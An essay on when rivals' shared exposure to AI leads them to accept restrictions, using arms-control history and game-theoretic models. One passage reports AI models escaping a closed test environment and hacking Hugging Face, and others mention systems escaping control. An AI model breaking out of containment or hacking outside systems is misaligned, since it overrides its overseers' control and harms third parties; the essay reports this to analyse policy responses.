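# When Shared Vulnerability to AI Leads Rivals to Agree on Restrictions

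## What it means for rivals to share a vulnerability to AI

In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Relations were poor, and earlier that month three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of stealing the output of American models, an accusation China rejected. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought an alert system could still work. He said it does not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first and only "acknowledges the existence of shared vulnerabilities" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

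The idea is much older than AI. Around 1960 the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based their theory of arms control on the common interests of potential enemies. Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls that this sounded odd at the time. Most people who cared about disarmament expected it either to follow better relations between the superpowers or to bring them about. Schelling and Halperin argued that hostile states had strong reasons to cooperate while still hostile, even in military policy, where their conflict was sharpest. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article, makes the point in terms of game theory, arguing that war is not zero-sum and so some arrangements leave both enemies better off.

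People now make the same argument about political parties and faked videos, about AI companies and catastrophic accidents, and about governments and cyber tools. The phrase "shared vulnerability" is loose enough to hide how much these situations differ.

### Rivals, exposure and restriction

Rivals are actors who compete for the same prize (votes, markets, military advantage) and would each gain if the other fell behind. An actor's exposure to a capability is the harm it would suffer if someone used the capability against it, or if the capability failed badly. Rivals share a vulnerability when both are exposed to the same capability and each knows the other is too. A restriction is a limit on building, using or releasing a capability, whether by law, treaty, public pledge or tacit restraint.

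Rivals can meet the definition of a shared vulnerability while each still tries to win. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, goes further, hoping that the two countries might come to see each other as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors.

The clause about knowledge matters because a government may know its own power grid is open to attack but believe its rival's is safe. It will then expect the rival to break any limit as soon as doing so is useful, and will have little reason to propose one. Jervis makes a related point by using "realize" in two senses, since rivals have to understand their common interest before they can achieve it. According to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Beijing had suddenly recognised that its own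 open-source AI was a bigger threat than it had thought. If Bessent is right, China had been exposed for some time before it recognised the threat.

Rivals can meet the definition without being equally exposed, and meeting it doesn't guarantee an agreement. An essay on the commentary site China-US Focus argues that the American and Chinese governments agree about several AI dangers, but that this has rarely led to practical cooperation because each first asks whether a proposal would help the other side. Shared vulnerability gives rivals a reason to accept limits, but each may also have a reason to cheat, a problem game theorists study as the prisoner's dilemma.

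Under the alert system, both countries could still build and release whatever they liked, as long as they contacted each other when something went wrong. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that little would change "in terms of actually dialling back competition". So the case that prompted Sun's remark shows a shared vulnerability leading rivals to consider cooperation, but not to accept limits.

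### Where the exposure comes from

An AI capability can harm an actor because a rival uses it on purpose, because an outsider such as a criminal group or a small state gets hold of it, or because a system fails or escapes its operators' control without anyone intending harm. Each of these dangers calls for a different kind of agreement.

The natural agreement against a rival's deliberate use of a weapon is a mutual limit, in which each side gives up something it wants on condition that the other does the same. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missile launchers on these terms, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Such limits are hard to accept, since both sides want the weapon, and each would gain from secretly breaking them.

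A bargain between rivals doesn't bind outsiders, so rivals who fear outsiders have to limit what they sell them. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it and heavy water from the United States. *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014) recounts how Washington then organised the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose seven founders included the Soviet Union. In 1975 the members agreed to restrain exports of sensitive technology and to sell items on a "trigger list" only under international safeguards. The superpowers gave up some freedom to sell but no warheads. The scheme depended on including every important seller, and American officials worried that France would undercut the rest.

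In May 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, Bessent spoke of a protocol to limit supply by keeping the most powerful AI models away from nonstate actors. Such a limit could burden the two countries unequally. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that almost all Chinese models are open source, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. They expect Beijing to treat pressure against open release as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry.

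Rivals have reason to warn each other about accidents, partly because one may mistake an accident for an attack. While the SALT delegations were negotiating over missiles, two working groups dealt with accidental war, and their work led to two agreements signed in September 1971. The U.S. Department of State published one of them, the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), with a short account of the talks. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each side must do the same if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and this could create such a risk. Each side must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

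In July 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment during a test of their cybersecurity skills, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, adds that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the intrusion. If the models had hacked a government network in a rival country instead, officials there might have had little time to work out whether anyone had ordered it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. Jiang proposes a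 military hotline on which a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Some accidents, such as those that spread radioactive fallout, cause harm even when everyone understands what happened. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a treaty on warning each other of nuclear accidents. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to it.

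The risk of accidents also gives rivals a reason to help each other with safety. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). A safer Soviet arsenal was good for Americans. But in *Keep your enemies safer*, Jeffrey Ding finds a mixed historical record of such help, and argues that features of the technology itself decide whether it is feasible. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early links were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. It is unclear how many AI safety techniques could be shared without giving away similarly sensitive information.

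One capability can expose a country to all of these dangers at once. A rival government could use a model that finds software flaws as a weapon, a gang that obtained the model could use it too, and the model may be hazardous during its own testing. A promise between Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's hospitals would do nothing about the gang, so it matters which dangers governments choose to discuss. Xiao's suggested agenda for the US–China dialogue has headings for misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions, and "systemic" problems such as lost jobs. It has no heading for deliberate use by the other government, though that danger is implicit in its suggestion that the two sides list categories of infrastructure to protect. The omission is probably tactful, since it is easier to discuss harms that neither government intends. Addressing those harms also doesn't require either government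 to give up a weapon. Job losses are not a shared vulnerability, at least where each country suffers them from its own use of AI and can respond without the other.

### Values, common enemies, deterrence and weakness

Rivals who share values may renounce a capability because they think using it is wrong, even if the other side could never use it against them. Rivals who share a vulnerability don't need to agree about right and wrong, and people who favour US–China talks tend to stress this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* concedes real differences in values and systems between the two countries and calls common cause on AI risk "a strategic choice". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told China Daily that the two could address these risks without broad trust or any compromise on national interests. The claim about national interests seems too optimistic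 where the danger is a rival's deliberate use of a capability, since a mutual limit requires each side to give something up.

Sharing a vulnerability to a capability is different from having a common enemy. Rivals who share a vulnerability are themselves among the capability's possible users or suppliers, or among those whose systems may go wrong, so an agreement has to bind them. By contrast, Bucknall and colleagues mention Sino-American agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency, which target criminals and put the two governments on the same side. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a borderline case. Its members feared new nuclear states and, in the words of an American staff paper, "even subnational groups". But the technology that worried them came from their own factories, so they had to restrict their own exports.

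Deterrence here means restraint through fear of retaliation, with or without an agreement. Strategists often use the word more broadly. *Understanding Deterrence*, for example, includes deterrence by denial, where an attacker holds back because it expects the attack to fail. Deterrence does not require shared exposure, since a strong state can deter a weak one that has no means of hurting it. It does not require negotiation either. Jervis notes that the restraint on poison gas lasted throughout the Second World War, though he suspects that one side or the other may have miscalculated its own interests. Deterrence can also support an agreement, when each side keeps to a limit because it expects that if it cheated, the other would abandon the limit too.

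Arms control and deterrence can call for opposite policies. In Jervis's account, arms control fails when one side does not believe the other's promise to hold back, and deterrence fails when one side does not believe the other's threat. A government that relies on threats may want its enemy's missiles to be easy to destroy. An advocate of arms control wants both sides' missiles to be safe, because a government that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to fire first. Shared vulnerability therefore gives both governments a reason for caution when their populations are exposed, but it can make them less cautious when their arsenals are exposed.

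Finally, a side may want limits simply because it is behind. In May 2026, five months before his remark about Beijing's sudden recognition of risk, Bessent said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States led in AI, and that there would be no such discussions if China were ahead, David Lawder of Reuters reported. China's weakness and its exposure to risk could both be part of the explanation, though an American official has obvious reasons to like both accounts. China's interest should fade as its models catch up if it comes from weakness, but grow as both sides' models become more dangerous if it comes from exposure.

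Weakness also affects the terms, because a leading country that can dictate them has little need of a reciprocal bargain. Bessent spoke of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI models and rolling them out to the world. According to a summary of her views in the aisafetychina newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted that China would not accept frameworks defined unilaterally by the United States.

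### Three invented cases

Two parties are competing in an election, and each can use AI to make a convincing video of the other's candidate taking a bribe. Both know they would suffer if such videos were made. This is the simplest form of shared vulnerability, in which each rival is threatened by the other's deliberate use of AI, and the two can address it by promising each other not to make such videos. That promise would not protect them from videos made by a foreign government or an individual acting alone. If they mostly fear outsiders like these, they have little to gain from restricting each other and should instead seek safeguards from the companies that make and distribute the tools.

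Suppose a strong state and a weak state run their hospitals and power stations on the same software, and a new AI tool can break into it. They share a vulnerability even if the damage would differ. It is unclear which has more to lose, since the strong state has better defenders but may also depend more on its networks. If the strong state repairs its systems first, its exposure falls close to zero while the weak state's does not, and they no longer share the vulnerability. The weak state can still ask for a limit, but it does so from a weaker bargaining position.

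Something a little like this began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public while selected organisations used it to strengthen their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. The parallel is imperfect, because fixing widely used software can protect Chinese users too.

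In the third case, lawmakers will regulate two AI companies if either one causes a disaster. Neither company can use anything against the other, but each would suffer from the other's accident, so the case fits the definition of a shared vulnerability. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, describes the same situation between countries, where a major failure on one side would bring a global backlash and sweeping restrictions that slow progress for both.

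Whether the companies share a vulnerability depends on how the legislature responds to accidents. If it punishes only the careless company, the careful one gains customers and may not mind the accident. If lawmakers will regulate regardless of accidents, a joint safety pledge is a response to outside pressure, perhaps an attempt to prevent stricter rules. Shared vulnerability explains the pledge only to the extent that the companies fear each other's accidents.

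### Telling the causes apart

Rivals that agree on a restriction rarely say candidly why, so one way to test whether shared vulnerability caused the agreement is to look at its timing. The agreement should follow a rise in vulnerability, or a change in what the rivals knew about it. The superpowers' ability to destroy each other was much the same under Leonid Brezhnev in the late 1970s as under Mikhail Gorbachev a decade later, so it cannot explain why Jervis saw the great obstacles to arms control disappear only under Gorbachev. Jervis credits changes inside the Soviet Union more than technology or the balance of power. But the agreements of 1971 and 1972 came without any liberalisation in Moscow, so mutual vulnerability was apparently enough for some limits, and political change made far more possible.

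The timing of an agreement can also mislead about its cause. In March 1974, two months before India's nuclear test, an American government committee proposed talks with other nuclear suppliers about new constraints. The Nuclear Suppliers Group looks like a response to the test, but the test seems to have sped up an effort already under way.

Another test is whether each side's restraint depends on the other's. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a case where reducing a risk required collective action. MacCarthy and Schonander disagree, arguing that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement and that each would have kept humans in control whatever the other did. Their reading is more plausible, since it is hard to see why a government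 would let a machine make this decision because its rival had. If so, fear that the other side would do this did not cause the restraint. The test works badly for accidents, though, because a government has reason to guard against its own accidents whatever its rival does. It may also help a rival do the same without asking for anything in return, as the United States did with Permissive Action Links.

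The terms of an agreement also help show why rivals made it. Rivals who agree because they are both vulnerable would restrict the capabilities that threaten them and care less about those that endanger only third parties. Shared values would lead to broader protection. If outside pressure produced the agreement, the terms would follow the wishes of whoever applied it, and compliance would weaken when the pressure stopped.

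Private records are the best evidence of why rivals agree to restrictions, and they tend to show several causes at once. In a staff paper of July 1974, American officials feared a greater danger of nuclear war, which is exposure, but also a loss of American influence. France had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and joined the suppliers' group with mixed motives. American officials thought that it disliked the spread of nuclear weapons and wanted to protect its own status as a nuclear power. It also depended on American enriched uranium, and its diplomats did not want to be "isolated". The terms reflected these motives, since France obtained decisions by consensus and an exemption for contracts it had already signed. This evidence is still one-sided, because the French files remain closed and the Americans were partly guessing. They did not know that the French president, Valéry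 Giscard d'Estaing, had become more worried about proliferation.

Comparable files on AI agreements will probably stay closed for decades. Until they open, the most useful cases to watch are those in which one rival becomes less exposed and the other does not, for instance because one has repaired its software. If the safer side then drops the limit, exposure was probably its reason for keeping it. If it keeps the limit, values, outside pressure or the fear of some other retaliation must be at least part of the reason.

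## How exposure can make restraint pay: a model with numbers

Exposure gives a rival a reason to accept a limit only if the harm it fears is large compared with what it would give up. A small model with two rivals, one capability and invented numbers makes this comparison exact. It can show which quantities matter and roughly how they trade off against each other, but not how likely any actual agreement is.

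### A single round

In each period, which might be a year or an election campaign, each rival either uses the capability against the other or refrains. A rival that uses it gains g and harms the other by h.

| What happens | Payoff to an actor | With g = 2 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 |
| It alone uses the capability | g | 2 |
| Both use it | g − h | −3 |
| The rival alone uses it | −h | −5 |

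If the rival refrains, the actor gets 2 by using the capability and 0 by refraining. If the rival uses it, the actor gets −3 by using it too and −5 by refraining. In both cases, using it is better by 2, which is g. The harm h does not affect the choice because refraining does not protect the actor, so fear of a capability is not by itself a reason to give it up.

Both rivals therefore use the capability and end up with −3 each, when they could have had 0. Each prefers a mutual ban to mutual use if h exceeds g. If the rivals differ, this has to be true of both, because a rival that gains more from its own use than it loses from the other's would rather have no ban.

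Game theorists call this situation the prisoner's dilemma. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) defines it by the order of the four payoffs. From best to worst, they are exploiting the other player, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being exploited. The payoffs in the table follow this order whenever h exceeds g. Schelling and Halperin described a similar situation in 1961, writing that the superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology" (quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin, 2026). They meant that the weapons might produce a war that neither side wanted.

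Governments can fall into this trap without considering mutual restraint. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum recommended building. As Jervis points out, it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which by its own reasoning was better than both building.

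### Repeated play

Rivals usually meet again, which changes the calculation. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an actor gives to a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. δ is low if the actor is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end. If an actor is perfectly patient but the relationship has a 10% chance of ending each period, δ is 0.9.

Suppose the rivals agree to refrain, and each will return to using the capability for good once it sees the other cheat. An actor that complies gets 0 in every period. An actor that cheats gets g now and g − h in every later period. The sum 1 + δ + δ² + … equals 1/(1 − δ), so those later periods are worth δ(g − h)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating doesn't pay if

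g + δ(g − h)/(1 − δ) ≤ 0,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ g/h.

For restraint to pay with g = 2 and h = 5, the next period has to count at least 40% as much as the present one. The harm h didn't affect the choice in a single round, but with repeated rounds a larger h lowers this threshold. Once the other side can respond, each actor's restraint protects it, and a more exposed actor has more to lose by provoking a response.

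Permanent retaliation is harsher than it needs to be. Axelrod's best-known strategy, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. With these payoffs, it deters cheating at the same threshold, g/h. Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the first with fourteen entries from professional game theorists and the second with sixty-two from six countries.

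Axelrod's most striking real-world evidence comes from the trenches of the First World War. Small units faced each other across the same ground for long periods, and soldiers often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. They did this without a treaty and against their commanders' orders. In a short version of the book, Axelrod concludes that cooperation depends less on trust than on how long the relationship will last.

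Restraint breaks down when both sides know when their relationship will end. In the last period there is no future to protect, so both cheat. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to protect in the period before it either, and by the same reasoning they cheat from the first period. The same applies if one side expects its rival to collapse. Axelrod cites Caesar's explanation that Pompey's allies deserted him because they thought his prospects hopeless. A capability that could win the whole contest at once is dangerous for the same reason, since the loser would be unable to retaliate.

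Even a high enough δ doesn't guarantee a ban. Mutual use remains stable too, because if the other side will use the capability whatever happens, an actor that refrains only adds to its own losses. Rivals who are already using the capability therefore need some way to start restraining themselves. Jervis suggests breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can watch what the other does and loses little if it has misjudged.

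### Cheating that goes unnoticed

So far each side has always known when the other cheated. In practice a party may suffer from a faked video without learning who made it, and a government may build a weapon that its rival doesn't know about. Let q be the chance that the other side notices one period of cheating and knows whom to blame. The threat of retaliation then counts for only a fraction q of its full value, and cheating doesn't pay if

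q ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δ(h − g)).

The condition is the same whether an actor plans to cheat once or to keep cheating until it is caught, because an actor that keeps cheating faces the same gamble in each period.

With g = 2, h = 5 and δ = 0.9, an actor would lose 3 in every later period if the ban ended, a total loss of 27 in today's terms. Cheating for one period gains it 2, so it should comply if the chance of being caught is at least 2/27, or 7.4%. If g rises to 4, the actor would lose only 1 a period, or 9 in today's terms, and the chance of being caught must be at least 4/9, or 44%. Doubling g raises the required detection probability sixfold because it increases the gain from cheating and also reduces the loss if the ban collapses. A shorter relationship also raises the requirement. In the first example, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises it from 7.4% to 67%.

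Modest detection can be enough to make restraint worthwhile when rivals have much more to lose than to gain, but even good detection may not be enough when the potential losses and gains are similar.

If detection is certain but takes n periods, neither side gains by cheating as long as δⁿ ≥ g/h. In the first example, the ban can survive a delay of up to eight periods, but only two if g = 4. Axelrod argues more generally that an arms control agreement can be stable only if each side can detect violations before they add up to too much.

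*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development between two leading powers. Both countries keep accumulating computing power during the pause, so the later one of them secretly resumed research, the faster it would advance and the less time its rival would have to respond. Detection that is good enough when rivals sign an agreement may therefore become inadequate later. In Gan's example, which uses assumed values, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start.

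False alarms and the risks of inspection complicate matters a good deal in practice. If retaliation is permanent, a single mistaken accusation ends the ban, which is a reason to prefer a more forgiving strategy. When Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive the other's last move, tit for tat still won. Detection may also be dangerous to the side under inspection, a problem central to the bargaining model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019).

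### Not knowing who will be stronger

The rivals in these examples know what the capability is worth to them. Often they don't, especially when the technology is new. Suppose an actor will turn out to be strong with probability p, in which case g = 4 and h = 3, and will otherwise be weak, with g = 1 and h = 6. Mutual use would bring it 1 if it is strong and −5 if it is weak. On average it would get

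p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5,

which is below zero if p is less than 5/6. So an actor can be fairly confident of ending up on top and still prefer a ban, because it would lose much more by being weak than it would gain by being strong. This is the logic of political insurance theory, in which politicians accept limits on power because they may one day be out of office.

If exactly one of the two rivals will be strong, their chances of being strong add up to one, and both want the ban only if p lies between 1/6 and 5/6. Outside that range, one rival is so likely to win that it has no reason to join.

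Once an actor learns that it is strong and will stay strong, however, it prefers mutual use to the ban. It will then leave unless leaving is difficult, as it might be if the ban is a law it can't repeal alone. The ban is safer if positions keep changing. Suppose chance decides anew each period who is strong, δ is 0.9, and both sides see any cheating. An actor that is strong today could gain 4 by cheating, but would then face mutual use in later periods, when it might be weak. It complies if p is below about 0.76.

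Uncertainty about a rival's intentions can also make agreement more likely. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes its rivals less sure of what it intends. A government that was certain its enemy would cheat now sees some chance that it won't, and may think an agreement worth the risk if it comes with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman's leading example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed while American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

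### What defence does to the bargain

A rival that can protect itself may not need the other's promise of restraint. If both sides in the first example (g = 2, h = 5) acquired a free defence that removed more than 60% of the harm, the remaining harm would be less than g, and neither side would want a ban any more.

The ban becomes harder to sustain well before that point. A defence that removes half of the harm leaves h at 2.5 and raises the required detection probability from 7.4% to 44%. If the defence removes between about 56% and 60% of the harm, both sides would still be better off with a ban, but with δ at 0.9 even perfect detection could not sustain one, because the threat of returning to mutual use is too weak.

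This result assumes that defence reduces the harm to the victim without reducing the gain to the attacker, which will often be wrong. If faked videos no longer persuade anyone, for example, the party that makes them gains nothing either. When g and h fall in the same proportion, their ratio and all the thresholds stay the same, so a ban is as easy to sustain as before, though the rivals have less at stake. Defence therefore undermines a ban mainly when it removes harm that was of little use to the attacker, or when only one side has it, as when the strong state repairs its hospital and power-station software first.

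### Shared hazards and the stag hunt

Some capabilities are dangerous to their users as well. Suppose that if either side uses the capability, both suffer an additional loss of 3, perhaps because the system may escape control. With g = 2 and h = 5, if only one side uses it, that side now gets −1 and the other gets −8. If both use it, each gets −6. A side should therefore refrain if it expects the other to refrain, since 0 is better than −1, but use the capability if it expects the other to use it, since −6 is better than −8.

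This is a stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau that Jervis retells. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to chase a rabbit, and if anyone does, those who stayed go hungry. Restraint is the best choice only when the others also show restraint. Nobody wants to cheat a reliable partner, so the difficulty is being confident that the other side will refrain. In the example, an actor should refrain if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

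Exposure can make this worse. If the loss to a lone refrainer doubles from 8 to 16, the actor needs to be 91% confident instead of 67%. Jervis regards the fear of being exploited as the strongest force driving states into arms races they would prefer to avoid. On his account, the best situation is one where a single betrayal does limited damage but a lasting breakdown does great harm. "Vulnerability" covers both kinds of loss, although the first discourages restraint and the second encourages it. A country that could recover from one surprise attack but not from ten years of them is a much better candidate for an agreement than one that the first attack would destroy.

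*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is a stag hunt (or "trust dilemma") because the winner would be in danger too. In a stag hunt, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that whether the race is a stag hunt depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be and how close they are in the race. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, they are in a stag hunt. If they think it would be less bad still, and particularly if they are almost level, they race even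 though both may think it will end badly. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

The invented numbers above give much the same result. A shared loss of less than 2 leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. A larger loss produces a stag hunt if the second user adds little to the danger, as when one uncontrolled system would be about as bad as two. But if the second user adds more than 2 to its own expected loss, it should refrain even when its rival does not, and no agreement is necessary. So whether a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt depends partly on how much a second racer adds to the risk, which we can't learn from the analogy.

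Extreme shared exposure is as useful for making threats as for proposing limits. If mutual use is so destructive that an actor would rather be the only victim than join in, the game becomes chicken. Each side then has an incentive to convince the other that it will go ahead regardless, so that the other backs down. Gavin stresses that Schelling recommended both mutual restraint and this kind of coercion at almost the same time. In July 1961 Schelling advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons in a conflict over Berlin should aim to raise the risk to the Soviet Union, with the destruction of targets incidental.

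### Why warnings are easier than limits

An agreement to warn each other of accidents avoids most of these problems. Suppose that staffing a hotline costs each government 1 a year and prevents misunderstandings that would lose each of them 5, but only if both staff it. Each gets 4 if both do, and a government that staffs the line alone gets −1. A government that stops answering gets 0 instead of 4. Because stopping brings no gain g, neither government needs inspectors or threats to keep the other on the line, and each only needs to expect that the other will answer.

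Schelling and Halperin defined arms control broadly enough to include such arrangements. Their definition, as Vaynman quotes it, covers cooperation between potential enemies to reduce the likelihood of war, its violence and the cost of preparing for it.

Real warnings are more complicated than those on the hotline. A government that reports an accident may reveal that it was running a secret programme, and one that attacked on purpose may claim it was an accident. Jervis adds that even leaders who prefer cooperation can't bind their successors to it. These are reasons for a government to withhold some warnings or doubt some it receives, but they are weaker than the temptation to use a weapon that works.

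### Five conditions

The model suggests five conditions under which shared vulnerability could lead rivals to restrict a capability and keep to the restriction:

1. Common loss: each expects to lose more from the other's use than it gains from its own, at least on average over the future, and believes that the other is in the same position.
2. A lasting relationship: each cares enough about later periods, expects no final round, and could still respond after being cheated.
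3. Detectable cheating: each side is likely enough to notice violations, and to notice them in time.
4. No cheaper way out: neither can get most of the benefit by defending itself, by outrunning the other or by sabotaging its programme.
5. Coverage of the actors who matter: the restriction binds those who would do most of the harm.

If outsiders would cause part of the harm whatever the two rivals agree, a ban between them removes only the rest, while each still gives up its own gain. With a gain of g = 2 and a harm of h = 5, the ban is worth having only if the rival accounts for more than 40% of the harm. Adding the outsiders to the agreement helps but makes it harder to enforce. Axelrod notes that in larger groups the damage from one member's cheating is spread over many victims, cheats may be anonymous, and no member can punish one offender without affecting everyone else.

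These conditions apply to limits that the rivals enforce themselves. If a court fines offenders, the fines can replace the threat of retaliation, and a relationship that is about to end is then less of a problem. For accident warnings, the second and third conditions matter much less, since hardly anyone gains by cheating. Rivals who meet all five conditions may still fail to agree, because mutual use is also stable.

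### Objections

The most serious objection is that rivals may care only about doing better than each other. If an actor values only the difference between its own payoff and its rival's, being the lone user is worth 7 in the symmetric example. Mutual restraint and mutual use are both worth 0, so a ban offers it no gain over mutual use. Axelrod acknowledges in a note that under this assumption the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma and constant defection is always the best strategy.

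Few rivals are that single-minded, so suppose an actor subtracts only half of its rival's payoff from its own. With g = 2 and h = 5, being the lone user is now worth 4.5 to it, and mutual use is worth −1.5. It still prefers a ban to mutual use, but with δ at 0.9 the required detection probability rises from 7.4% to 33%. The required probability keeps rising as the actor cares more about relative gains, and if it subtracts more than about 78% of its rival's payoff, even perfect detection can't sustain the ban.

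Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argues that the relative-gains problem is real for two actors in a prisoner's dilemma but much smaller if the underlying situation is different, and the abstract adds that it shrinks further with more than two competitors. The stag hunt above partly supports this. An actor that subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own is tempted to cheat there too, because the rival would suffer so much more, but an 11% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, treats concern for relative gains as varying with a state's circumstances rather than fixed. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other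 reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. The objection has obvious force for the United States and China, which each describe AI as a contest for leadership, but less for accident warnings, where neither side gains an advantage over the other.

Another objection is that g and h are beliefs. Jervis says that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from their actual vulnerability, and Roussel and colleagues say the same of the danger from superintelligence. The British officers who forgot that neither side had to build a railway had the wrong payoff table. This limits the model's use for prediction, since nobody can work out the payoffs from the technology alone. It also means that new evidence of harm can make an agreement possible even when the technology has not changed. Because governments know that beliefs matter, they have reason to mislead each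 other. Jervis says a state that wants cooperation should understate what it could gain by exploiting its rival. But if it stresses how much it needs the agreement, the rival may demand more in return.

A third difficulty is that governments, parties and companies are not single actors. Axelrod replies that a state's behaviour can follow the pattern of the game even when it results from bureaucratic conflict. That is true, but it leaves open who within the state bears the harm. A cyber agency might receive the whole gain of 2 from an operation while bearing only 1 of the 5 in harm that its country would suffer in return. The agency would then oppose a ban that would benefit the country. *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists problems of control, imperfect intelligence and deliberate misrepresentation among the sources of uncertainty that complicate efforts to slow an arms race. But divisions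 within one side can also favour restraint. In the trenches, the generals wanted constant attrition, but the soldiers who would have suffered the retaliation arranged a truce.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues more broadly that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that scholars need better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. Including repetition, imperfect detection and changing positions partly addresses this criticism. A model with these features still leaves out most of what diplomats spend their time on, such as defining exactly what counts as use and negotiating what each side gets in exchange for agreeing to stop.

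## Equal exposure: party rules on election deepfakes

Political insurance theory is best known for explaining why governing parties that may lose office create courts that limit their own power. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg compared the constitutional courts of South Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia. South Korean politicians negotiated a new constitution in 1987, when several evenly matched leaders each had a chance of winning the presidency, and agreed on a strong court that citizens could petition directly. Taiwan's Nationalist Party, which had dominated the island for decades, had less to fear from a successor and kept the court there weaker.

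Matthew Stephenson's article *When the Devil Turns* (2003) describes the bargain as a repeated game. Each party, while in office, obeys court rulings it dislikes so that the other will do the same once in office. In the model, this works if both parties have a realistic chance of winning, care enough about the future and dislike risk, and if the judges are moderate enough that obeying them is bearable.

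Close competition can also have the opposite effect. Maria Popova compared Russia and Ukraine in *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies* (2012) and found that courts were more politicised in Ukraine, where elections were more competitive, because insecure politicians pressured judges to help them win. An uncertain election makes a party more afraid of what its rival might do, but it also makes any advantage more valuable.

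The idea that parties support strong courts as insurance against losing power applies only loosely to deepfake laws. A court restrains whoever governs, but a deepfake law binds both parties in every campaign, and the loser of an election can go on making fakes. The relevant uncertainty is therefore about which party gains more from them. When two parties have similar access to cheap tools and don't know which will use them better, even one that is fairly confident of coming out ahead may prefer a ban. Being out of office matters mainly for enforcement, since officials from the winning party may decide which videos are deceptive. A party that expects to lose might therefore oppose a deepfake law for the same reason that it wants a strong court, which is to limit what the winner can do to it.

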